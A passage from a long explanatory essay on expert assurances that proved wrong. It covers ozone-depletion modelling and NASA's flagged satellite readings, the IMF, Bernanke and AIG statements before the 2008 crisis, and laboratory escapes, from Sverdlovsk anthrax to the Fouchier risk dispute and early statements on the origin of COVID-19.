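4. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl<sub>2</sub>) into single atoms, which destroy ozone for weeks, until the air warms and the vortex breaks up.

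The modellers had included only reactions between gases. As Rowland put it in early 1986, "The chemistry's not there." This was an argument failure, meaning a flaw in the model behind an estimate. A wider margin of error calculated from the same model would not have accounted for it.

Other scientists suspected that the solar cycle or rising ozone-poor air had caused the hole. According to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause. The 1994 international ozone assessment, available from the US agency NOAA, found that even models that included surface reactions underestimated ozone loss by factors of 1.3 to 3.

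### The manufacturers' summary

Chemists had considered these surface reactions years earlier. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) summarizes the research that CFC makers had funded. The Chemical Manufacturers Association issued it on 1 June 1985, weeks after the Halley paper. Its entry for projects numbered 1975 and 1976 describes work by J. W. Birks at the University of Illinois. Birks tested the reaction in step 3, and a similar one between chlorine nitrate and water, on walls coated with sulfuric acid, which occurs as droplets throughout the stratosphere. He found both reactions too slow to matter there.

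Another entry covers a newer study by R. Atkinson at the University of California, Riverside, who wanted to measure the same two reactions between gases. Earlier measurements were uncertain because solid surfaces seemed to speed up both reactions strongly, so Atkinson planned to limit this interference by using large chambers, which have little wall area for their volume.

Each decision was reasonable, because anyone measuring a reaction between gases has to exclude reactions on the container walls, and Birks's tests were only exploratory. But sulfuric acid was not the most important surface, and the entry on Birks doesn't give the temperature of the tests. Temperature turned out to be crucial. By 1994 there was evidence that chlorine nitrate does react with water on sulfuric acid droplets when they are cold enough.

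The ozone chemists had thought of the right reactions and tested them, but left them out because of a result that did not hold in the coldest part of the stratosphere. They needed to repeat the test under Antarctic conditions, not list more possible reactions. This omission therefore differs from the unmentioned power surge at Chernobyl and the neglected tsunami danger at Fukushima.

The manufacturers had begun funding research in 1972, two years before Rowland and Molina's warning, and had since committed $16.9 million to projects. In their summary, they called the ozone theory a matter of "serious concern". But they also gave the public a reason to wait, with an assurance that there was time for the necessary experiments "without significant risk to the health and welfare of the population".

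The manufacturers wanted to wait for "convincing measurements" but set no deadline for them. The academy had recommended watching ozone through two sunspot cycles, or about 22 years, to separate natural changes from human ones. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the rate that the RAND Corporation then forecast for the next decade, CFC output would have almost doubled in that time. The effects of waiting were also hard to undo, because CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere.

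In March 1988 a NASA-led panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone over most of the United States had fallen by about 2.3 percent since 1969. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Drop in Ozone Level Worse Than Expected*, this was more than twice the loss scientists had expected. Over Australia and New Zealand the loss was about 4 percent, which the panel estimated was enough to raise skin cancer there by at least 20 percent over two decades. The manufacturers' assurance failed because much of this damage had already happened when they gave it.

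The academy's estimates are harder to judge because they were projections of eventual loss, and none of the panels offered them as a promise of safety. They were poor forecasts, however. By 1994 scientists were measuring losses of 4 to 5 percent a decade at middle latitudes, although they found little or no decline in the tropics. A single decade's loss at middle latitudes therefore matched or exceeded the total that the 1984 panel had expected worldwide.

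### NASA's flagged readings

According to a popular story, NASA's satellite recorded the hole years before British scientists reported it, but its software discarded the readings. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* gives a milder version, in which the software set the low values aside and the scientists overlooked them.

Bhartia and McPeters, both NASA scientists, agree that the software flagged the readings but deny that anyone overlooked them. The software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing measurements of ultraviolet light with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.) The software flagged results below 180 units because it could not calculate them reliably, but it did not delete them.

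NASA was about nine months behind, so its team did not process the satellite's readings for October 1983 until mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team noticed the unusual number of flags within hours. It first suspected the satellite, then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal values of about 300 units. The ground readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. In October 1984, new data from the same station supported the satellite's readings. The team submitted a summary that December for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out between those dates.

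Farman was more critical of NASA. In an oral history interview, which a reader quoted in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's article, he said that the agency had flagged about 70 percent of that October's data and that "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in defending their colleagues, but the December 1984 summary supports their account.

NASA also missed an earlier chance. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three British scientists, wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone at Halley. An official there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. Even if it had, the team could not have answered for another eight months.

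NASA had good reason to distrust its instruments. Donald Heath, who led the satellite team, also reported that ozone at the latitudes of the United States was falling by about 1.5 percent a year. The 1988 panel found that the satellite instruments had deteriorated, which made the global loss look much larger than it was. The months-long delay over Antarctica was therefore mostly a failure of checking and communication. Nobody at NASA had used the satellite readings to assure the public that ozone was safe.

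### Action before proof

Rowland and Molina had raised the alarm eleven years before the Halley paper appeared, and governments were already negotiating by then. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research but set no limits on CFCs. Manufacturers suggested in June 1986 that safe substitutes might be possible at a high enough price. By September an industry lobbying group and DuPont, a major producer, supported limits. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

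Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still gathering the decisive evidence in Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the hole directly influenced the signing, but they think it did much to persuade the public and policymakers to accept the cuts. The manufacturers' assurance probably did less harm than it could have, because governments did not wait for all the proof the industry had asked for.

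The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

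Weather still makes the hole vary from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because the polar vortex was unusually strong, but NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century.

Leaks from chemical plants could delay the ozone layer's recovery. The Montreal Protocol largely exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as raw material for other products. Forecasters had assumed that about 0.5 percent of this material leaks into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 3.6 percent, enough to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years if the leak rate doesn't fall.

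## Did economists and bankers rule out the 2008 crisis?

Unlike the ozone modellers, economists had many earlier cases to learn from, because banks have failed in waves for centuries. But by the mid-2000s, a long spell of steady growth had persuaded many of them that rich countries could avoid serious recessions. American house prices peaked in 2006, and by mid-2007 growing numbers of subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records) were defaulting on their mortgages. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the trouble became the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

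Only one of three statements from those years comes close to ruling out the crisis, though critics often quote all three as proof that experts had done so.

### What the IMF, Bernanke and Cassano said

In April 2006, officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member governments, called the near-term outlook for financial stability "as good as it gets", according to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006). One reason for this optimism was that banks were selling many of their loans to investors, or paying other firms to bear the loss if borrowers defaulted, so that the loss from a bad loan would be spread among many investors instead of falling on one bank. The IMF's executive directors agreed that this had made the financial system "more resilient and stable", according to the summing-up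 of their discussion published with the stability report (IMF, 2006).

The directors cautioned that they lacked the data to see where the risks had gone and that no severe downturn had yet tested the new markets. Their main worry about mortgages was subprime loans, but they thought trouble in the weaker parts of the market was "unlikely to pose systemic risks".

Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was also cautious. On 28 March 2007 he told a congressional committee that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke 2007, *The economic outlook*). He reasoned that variable-rate subprime loans made up slightly less than 10 percent of mortgages and that most other mortgages were performing well. He also warned that the housing slump could be worse than he expected, perhaps because of subprime loans. The Christian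 Science Monitor's *The Fed speaks* quotes his forecast without its opening words, "At this juncture", and puts it under the heading "Risks are 'contained'", which also omits "likely".

A forecast that something is "likely" can be wrong perhaps one time in three, so we can't infer much about Bernanke's judgement from a single miss. But in practice his statement worked as an assurance, because the Federal Reserve still regarded inflation as its main concern and kept interest rates at 5.25 percent. At a later hearing of the same committee, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess "has not been contained", according to the Joint Economic Committee transcript. By April 2008 Bernanke was conceding that "a recession is possible", The Washington Times (2008) reported.

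Joseph Cassano ran the division of the American insurer AIG that sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a borrower or a bond defaults. On 9 August 2007, an analyst asked what economic conditions could cause losses on the swaps that covered pools of mortgages and other debts. Cassano replied that it was hard "to even see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a single dollar on any of them, according to AIG's *Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007). He was talking about one part of the business. AIG had sold $465 billion of such protection, of which $64 billion covered pools that included some American subprime debt.

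Even so, Cassano's claim was stronger than his division's calculations, which did not put a loss outside the realm of reason. AIG required each deal to show no loss in 99.85 percent of simulations of a severe recession, which allowed a 0.15 percent chance of loss. The $64 billion was spread over 103 deals. If each deal only just met the standard and they failed independently, the chance of a loss on at least one in such a recession was 1 − 0.9985<sup>103</sup>, or about 14 percent. If they all failed together, that chance could have been as low as 0.15 percent.

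### How risky loans came to look safe

Suppose a bank pools 100 equal mortgages. Each has a 5 percent chance of defaulting at some point, and a default wipes out the whole loan. (Real lenders recover much of the money by selling the house. About 20 percent of the subprime mortgages made in 2000 defaulted, but the pools lost only 6.5 percent.) The bank sells the pool in three slices. Junior investors bear the first 10 defaults, middle investors the next 10, and senior investors any after that.

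If the borrowers default independently of one another, then

chance of exactly *k* defaults = [100! / (*k*! × (100 − *k*)!)] × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>100 − *k*</sup>

Adding this up for every *k* from 21 to 100 gives a chance of about 1 in 48 million that the senior investors lose anything.

Now suppose house prices have a 1 in 10 chance of falling nationally. If they fall, each borrower has a 32 percent chance of defaulting, because people who owe more than their house is worth cannot sell it to repay the loan. If prices don't fall, each borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting. The average chance of default is still 5 percent, since (0.1 × 32%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 5%.

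| | Independent defaults | With a 1 in 10 chance of a national slump |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the middle slice loses money | 1.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the senior slice loses money | 1 in 48 million | 10% |

The senior slice is now almost five million times as likely to lose money, although each mortgage is, on average, no more likely to default. An analyst who knew only the average default rate could not tell the two cases apart. The IMF relied on this kind of average in April 2006, when it argued that a housing slowdown would probably do little harm to banks because mortgage defaults "have been low historically".

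Many of AIG's deals involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks made by combining slices of many mortgage pools into a new pool and slicing that again. Andy Foster, a colleague of Cassano's, told analysts that this gave AIG "subordination upon subordination", meaning one cushion on top of another.

The second cushion helps only if the pools fail independently. Among the middle slices of 100 pools like the one above, about one will lose money if all the defaults are independent, so a new senior slice that can withstand 20 such failures is extremely safe. But a national slump would wipe out almost all 100 middle slices together, so the new senior slice still has about a 10 percent chance of loss.

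AIG's analysts allowed for the possibility that defaults would be linked. They simulated a recession lasting the whole life of each deal and limited how much of any one type of debt a pool could hold. But the 99.85 percent figure still depended on the model's assumptions about how strongly a recession would link borrowers' defaults.

### The danger AIG left out

On the same call, AIG's chief risk officer said credit-rating agencies expected subprime mortgages made in 2006 to lose 11 to 14 percent, about twice the loss on those made in 2000. He found this reassuring because investors in the top-rated AAA securities would lose nothing until losses passed about 25 percent. He estimated that even if house prices fell by 30 to 40 percent, 45 to 60 percent of borrowers would have to default before the two highest-rated slices were affected.

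The market value of AIG's swaps fell long before anyone knew how many borrowers would default. In December 2007 Cassano put the loss in value at $1.5 billion. Claims Journal's *AIG's Net Loss for Q2* (2008) reported that AIG took a charge of about $5.56 billion on the swaps in the second quarter of 2008 alone. The US government eventually committed up to $182 billion to support AIG, according to *AIG Statement Summary* (2010).

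AIG's chief executive had said on the August call that market disruptions might cause unrealised losses but that these would be "non-economic". This was true only as long as AIG did not have to pay anyone before the market recovered. But buyers of its swaps could demand cash as security when the insured debts fell in value, and Goldman Sachs was already doing so. *AIG Goldman supporting docs* (2010), a timeline prepared for the official inquiry into the crisis, cites an email that Alan Frost, an AIG employee, wrote one week after the call. He said AIG had handed over $450 million "to get everyone to chill out" and predicted more such demands. Goldman had also bought $575 million of protection against a default by AIG itself, and it bought another $700 million in September.

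AIG's published case for safety dealt mostly with whether borrowers would repay, and much less with whether AIG could find enough cash in the meantime. Cassano's assurance failed on the ordinary meaning of his words, because few investors who heard that AIG could not lose a dollar would have expected a charge of more than $5 billion within a year. A defender could argue that he meant losses from defaults, and that a fall in market value does not prove him wrong.

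The IMF's argument about spreading risk had a similar gap. After the first subprime losses, an IMF paper acknowledged that the new markets had also tied banks, insurers and hedge funds more closely together, which could magnify a shock.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

By the month of Cassano's remark, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, explained that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If daily results follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, and moves quickly become very rare as they get larger.

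One commentator wrote that Goldman's models implied such events would happen once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) showed that the models implied they would be far rarer than that.

| Size of one-day loss, in standard deviations | How often the normal distribution implies it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Once in 44 trading days |
| 3 | Once in 3 years |
| 5 | Once in about 14,000 years |
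| 7 | Once in 3 billion years |
| 25 | Once in about 10<sup>135</sup> years |

"How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?" compared a single day with a 25-standard-deviation market move to winning the British National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. The paper asked whether investors would rather have a manager who was "incredibly unlucky or just plain incompetent".

Real markets have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than the normal distribution implies. Dowd and his co-authors dismissed this objection too quickly in a footnote, arguing that multiplying the probability by 10<sup>100</sup> would make no practical difference. On one standard fat-tailed curve (Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom), a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 2,000 years. If Goldman had also measured its standard deviation in calm months, and the true figure was five times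 larger, the moves were only 5 standard deviations. Both explanations support their main point, because each means that the model was wrong.

Partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had offered a similar excuse when it failed in 1998, calling their loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. The trader and writer Nassim Taleb answers them with Bayes' theorem in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). The fat-tailed curve above makes a loss of that size about 10<sup>19</sup> times as probable as the normal distribution does. Someone who began with odds of a billion to one in favor of the normal distribution should put the odds at about ten billion to one against it after a single day with such a loss.

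Bankers had reason to trust these models because they worked on most days. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a widely used method on about four years of prices for 30 large American companies. The method, which assumed normally distributed returns, did well at estimating the loss that a bank should exceed on 5 percent of days, but understated rarer and larger losses. Its success on ordinary days was therefore very little evidence of how it would perform in a crash.

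### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, described much of the danger at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), he argued that fund managers had growing incentives to take risks and that low interest rates made this worse. Credit default swaps were multiplying, and if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and the whole system could run short of cash.

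Rajan asked people to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn", but he did not predict one. The IMF put his speech on its website and did nothing more. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that colleagues had thought his scenario improbable, because most of them saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said that some departments had not wanted Rajan to lead on financial matters. He and his colleagues may therefore have agreed that a crisis was unlikely, but they disagreed about whether to prepare for one.

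The evaluators blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a culture that discouraged dissent. The IMF's exercise for identifying vulnerable countries, set up after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, left out the advanced economies. The IMF also relied largely on what the American and British authorities said about the health of their own banks.

Groupthink cannot fully explain the IMF's public message, because many people inside the Fund did not believe it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 stability report, along with the Fund's management and many directors, were unconvinced that financial innovation had made the system "more resilient". The directors' published summing-up still endorsed the claim, so the public heard more confidence than the experts' private discussions justified, as had happened with British beef.

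The evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were. But the IMF was still offering reassurance well after the trouble began. In April 2008 it estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which senior officials in some rich countries called alarmist. That summer, shortly before Lehman collapsed, the Fund's management declared that "the worst news are behind us". Dominique Strauss-Kahn, who already headed the Fund by then, called the failure to warn a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem*.

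### How often forecasters see a recession coming

Economists rarely predict recessions well in advance, so their failure to foresee the 2008 crisis may not have been unusual. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, counting any year in which output fell as a recession. By April of the year before, the average private forecast had predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions. By October of the recession year, it had predicted 118. The IMF's forecasts were about equally poor.

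In the 1,153 country-years without a recession, private forecasters had wrongly predicted one only 8 times by April of the year before. They could have caught more recessions by predicting them more often, but they would also have raised more false alarms.

Economists had not necessarily ruled out the other 148 recessions. A growth forecast is usually a single number, which can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose a forecaster sees an 88 percent chance that the economy will grow by 3.5 percent and a 12 percent chance that it will shrink by 3 percent. The weighted average is growth of about 2.7 percent. A forecaster who published that figure every year would miss every recession, even if the probabilities were exactly right.

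The harm comes when somebody reads the growth figure as a promise. The same data show how often that reader would have been wrong.

| What the reader knew | Country-years | Recessions among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast at all | 1,306 | 153 | 11.7% |
| Growth forecast from the previous April | 1,293 | 148 | 11.4% |
| Growth forecast from October of the same year | 1,155 | 35 | 3.0% |

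The April forecast was almost useless as an assurance that there would be no recession, since the risk was nearly the same without it. Many countries shrank together after 2008, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent recessions. An and colleagues suspect that forecasters missed recessions more from a lack of information than from reluctance to give bad news, because they underestimated booms too.

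Later work gives no sign that forecasting has improved. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Optimism may also do harm. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) used a statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence, and found that recessions were more likely in countries where earlier growth expectations had been too high. A likely explanation is that people borrow against growth that never arrives.

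### The bank failures of 2023

After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, and tested how banks would cope with a severe downturn. Several banks still failed in March 2023. Interest rates had risen fast, which cut the market value of the long-term bonds and home loans banks held. On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover a loss of nearly $2 billion on securities it had sold. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank two days later, according to Kitco's *IMF warns bank failures highlight 'perilous' financial stability risks* (2023). Signature Bank failed two days after that, and the Swiss authorities backed UBS's takeover of its rival Credit Suisse.

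These failures count against an official's assurance only if that official had ruled out such a run beforehand, and requiring banks to hold more capital does not rule one out. The IMF made its comparison with 2008 after the failures, in April, when *Global Financial System Tested by Higher Inflation and Interest Rates* (2023) cited the extra capital and the stress tests as reasons this episode was different. Yet Silicon Valley Bank ran into much the same danger that AIG had played down in 2007. A government bond that loses value when interest rates rise still pays in full at maturity, but a bank may have to sell it at a loss before then if depositors demand their money back.

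## What was said about laboratory escapes, and what escaped?

People can catch an infection in a laboratory without noticing it, and their employers can keep quiet about it, so any count of escapes is a minimum. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, with a modest number of deaths.

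### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city about 850 miles east of Moscow, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American intelligence analysts suspected Compound 19, a military installation in the city, after finding signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the suspicion in March 1980 in an article headed "A Germ of Lying".

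Two prominent Moscow physicians supported the meat story with scientific details in a Soviet journal. They wrote that contaminated feed had probably infected privately owned animals, and that anthrax bacteria had been found in meat from two households with human cases (Federation of American Scientists, 1988). Some independent American experts thought their own government's case was weak. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that military researchers had caused the epidemic while trying to make a germ weapon (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

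The scientific proof came two years later in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), which mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, and contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lined up with it.

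Senior officials almost certainly lied. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said he and his colleagues had known the meat story was "utter nonsense," according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. He also said that the KGB had come to his office and removed the medical records. Soviet leaders had a strong motive to lie, because the truth would have shown that they were breaking an international ban on biological weapons that they had signed. What the Moscow physicians knew is less clear.

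### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox in 1978, a year after the world's last natural case. Her mother caught it too but survived. Researchers kept the virus on the floor below Parker's workplace. A government inquiry under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter concluded that the virus had most likely reached her through a service duct. The authorities prosecuted the university, but several experts disputed that route and the court acquitted it. The laboratory nevertheless remains the only plausible source.

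Official advisers on dangerous pathogens had inspected the laboratory before the outbreak and let the work continue. They had reason to be wary, because a milder smallpox outbreak in 1966 had also begun with a photographer at the same medical school.

The SARS coronavirus spread to many countries in 2003 and escaped from laboratories at least three times after that epidemic ended. A student in Singapore and a researcher in Taiwan caught it in 2003, but neither infected anyone else. The student had been working on a different virus, and a review panel traced the infection to a contaminated sample. In Beijing in 2004, an outbreak that began with laboratory workers infected nine people and killed one. The World Health Organization had urged laboratories to handle the virus more carefully a few months earlier, so the Beijing outbreak is not evidence that its advice was wrong.

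In August 2007, cattle in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people but can ruin farmers. Suspicion fell on the nearby Pirbright site, which a government-funded institute shared with the vaccine maker Merial. In the first days, both said they had found no breach of safety procedures. This was the weaker kind of "no evidence" statement, because nobody had yet looked properly. The British safety regulator later concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms.

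As at Fukushima, the people responsible had known of the weakness for years, but they had not agreed who should pay to repair the drains. Accidents had also released this virus at least 13 times in Europe between 1960 and 1993, or about once every two and a half years.

### The flu of 1977

A laboratory escape may have caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. H1N1 influenza died out in people in 1957 but reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread around the world. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, yet this one was almost genetically identical to strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Somebody had probably kept it in storage. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had no immunity because they had never been exposed to it. Estimates of the death toll vary widely.

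Researchers still dispute how the virus got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work, but notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical of experimental live vaccines. The virus may therefore have escaped from a vaccine trial. Virologists writing in WHO's bulletin in 1978 ruled out a laboratory source because the laboratories concerned had either never kept the virus or not worked with it for a long time. Their assurance was wrong if the virus came from a laboratory accident, but a vaccine trial would not strictly contradict it.

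### Estimating the risk of a pandemic

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in flu research. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research of this kind. (Biologists had called a pause of their own before the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.)

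Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk from past accidents. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years. Models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives

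(4 / 2,044) × 5% ≈ 0.01%

(4 / 2,044) × 60% ≈ 0.1%

That is roughly one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 years of work at a single laboratory. By 2017, 14 laboratories were doing such research on bird flu. If each had run that risk for 10 years, the chance of at least one pandemic would have been between 1.4 and 13 percent.

Lipsitch and Inglesby put the possible death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because they assumed that 24 percent of 7 billion people would be infected and 1 percent of those would die, which gives about 17 million deaths. Their estimate of the average toll, at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, is consistent with 17 million.

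The infection rate could be wrong in either direction. The 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, while the 4 infections come only from level 3, so the true rate at level 3 was higher. Records from a US government institute gave about one infection per 100 full-time years of work. But laboratories that alter flu viruses usually take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 infections that American laboratories of all safety levels reported from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else.

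### Where "33 billion years" came from

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection that spread to someone else would happen at his laboratory "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He called the risk "negligible", given that the Earth is about 5 billion years old. The figure covers one laboratory with 10 staff and includes infections that spread without causing a pandemic.

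He started from the same American records and the same 5 to 60 percent range, then lowered the risk in eight ways.

| Reason for lowering the risk | Divides the risk by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts staff instead of laboratories, and his has only 10 | 3.4 | People with access may rarely go in |
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | The record is too short to show this |
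| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumed, without data |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Many staff in the records were already vaccinated |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone must notice the exposure |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Critics put it at 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | Someone must notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Nobody has tested this in people |

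Together these divide the risk by about 40 million, mostly through the two factors of 100 and the factor of 10. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions worked, and he used the words "I assume" when he gave the factor of 10.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to almost every step, including Fouchier's inference that the rate must be below 1 in 2,044 because there had been no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. A higher rate could easily produce no infections by luck. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of no infections in *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 2,044 years, that is about 0.15 percent, so the record could not rule out a rate almost as high as the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had started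 with.

Fouchier also multiplied safeguards that can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In his calculation they cut the risk to 1/5 × 1/100, or 0.2 percent of what it would otherwise be. Suppose instead that staff miss one exposure in ten, and that those cases get neither drugs nor quarantine. The share of the risk that remains is then

0.1 + (0.9 × 1/5 × 1/100) ≈ 10%

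This is about 50 times as much. One in ten may be generous, since investigators could not find a direct cause for most laboratory infections. Investors made a similar mistake when they treated mortgage defaults as independent.

Some accidents bypass the safeguards altogether, which is a worse problem. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high-security laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Fouchier left this pathway out of his calculation. Even if it led to an infection that spread to others only once in a million laboratory-years, that would still be 33,000 times as likely as the event he described.

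Lipsitch and Inglesby also noticed that Fouchier had become more reassuring about the virus itself. If viruses adapted to ferrets pose little danger to people, experiments on them are also less useful for identifying which natural strains are dangerous.

Fouchier had a professional stake in the research, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing publicly for the pause. The US National Institutes of Health hired an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That wide range rests on weak data. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked on the assessment, called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

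Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, since natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years. This is probably right, but the margin is uncertain. If a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, as "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" assumes, Gryphon's range implies a worldwide risk of 0.008 to 0.4 percent a year. Natural pandemics, at about 3.3 percent a year, would then be 8 to 400 times as likely as laboratory ones.

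A risk estimate 10 or even 100 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's would be defensible for a laboratory with Fouchier's precautions, but nothing in the accident record supports one 40 million times lower.

### Early statements about COVID-19

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The first known cases were in Wuhan, a Chinese city with markets that sold live wild animals and an institute of virology that studied bat coronaviruses. Scientists made confident public statements about the origin within weeks.

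On 19 February 2020 The Lancet published a statement by 27 scientists who wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited genetic studies from several countries. But their wording covered theories of an accidental laboratory escape as well as claims about bioweapons, and laboratory accidents had already happened with SARS. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, but The Lancet published a fuller disclosure from Daszak in June 2021.

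Kristian Andersen and four other scientists made a more detailed case in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in Nature Medicine on 17 March 2020. They concluded that nobody had purposely manipulated the virus, and said they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". They acknowledged that more data could shift the balance of evidence. Officials repeatedly cited the paper, as the White House complains in *Lab Leak* (2025).

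In private Andersen had been much less sure. A committee of the US House of Representatives later published the authors' messages. In early February 2020 he wrote that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely", because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work and the molecular data fitted. The authors say that new evidence, including related viruses in pangolins, changed their minds. But in mid-April, a month after publication, Andersen wrote that he was still not fully convinced that the virus had never been grown in a laboratory. The paper gave readers no hint of such doubts.

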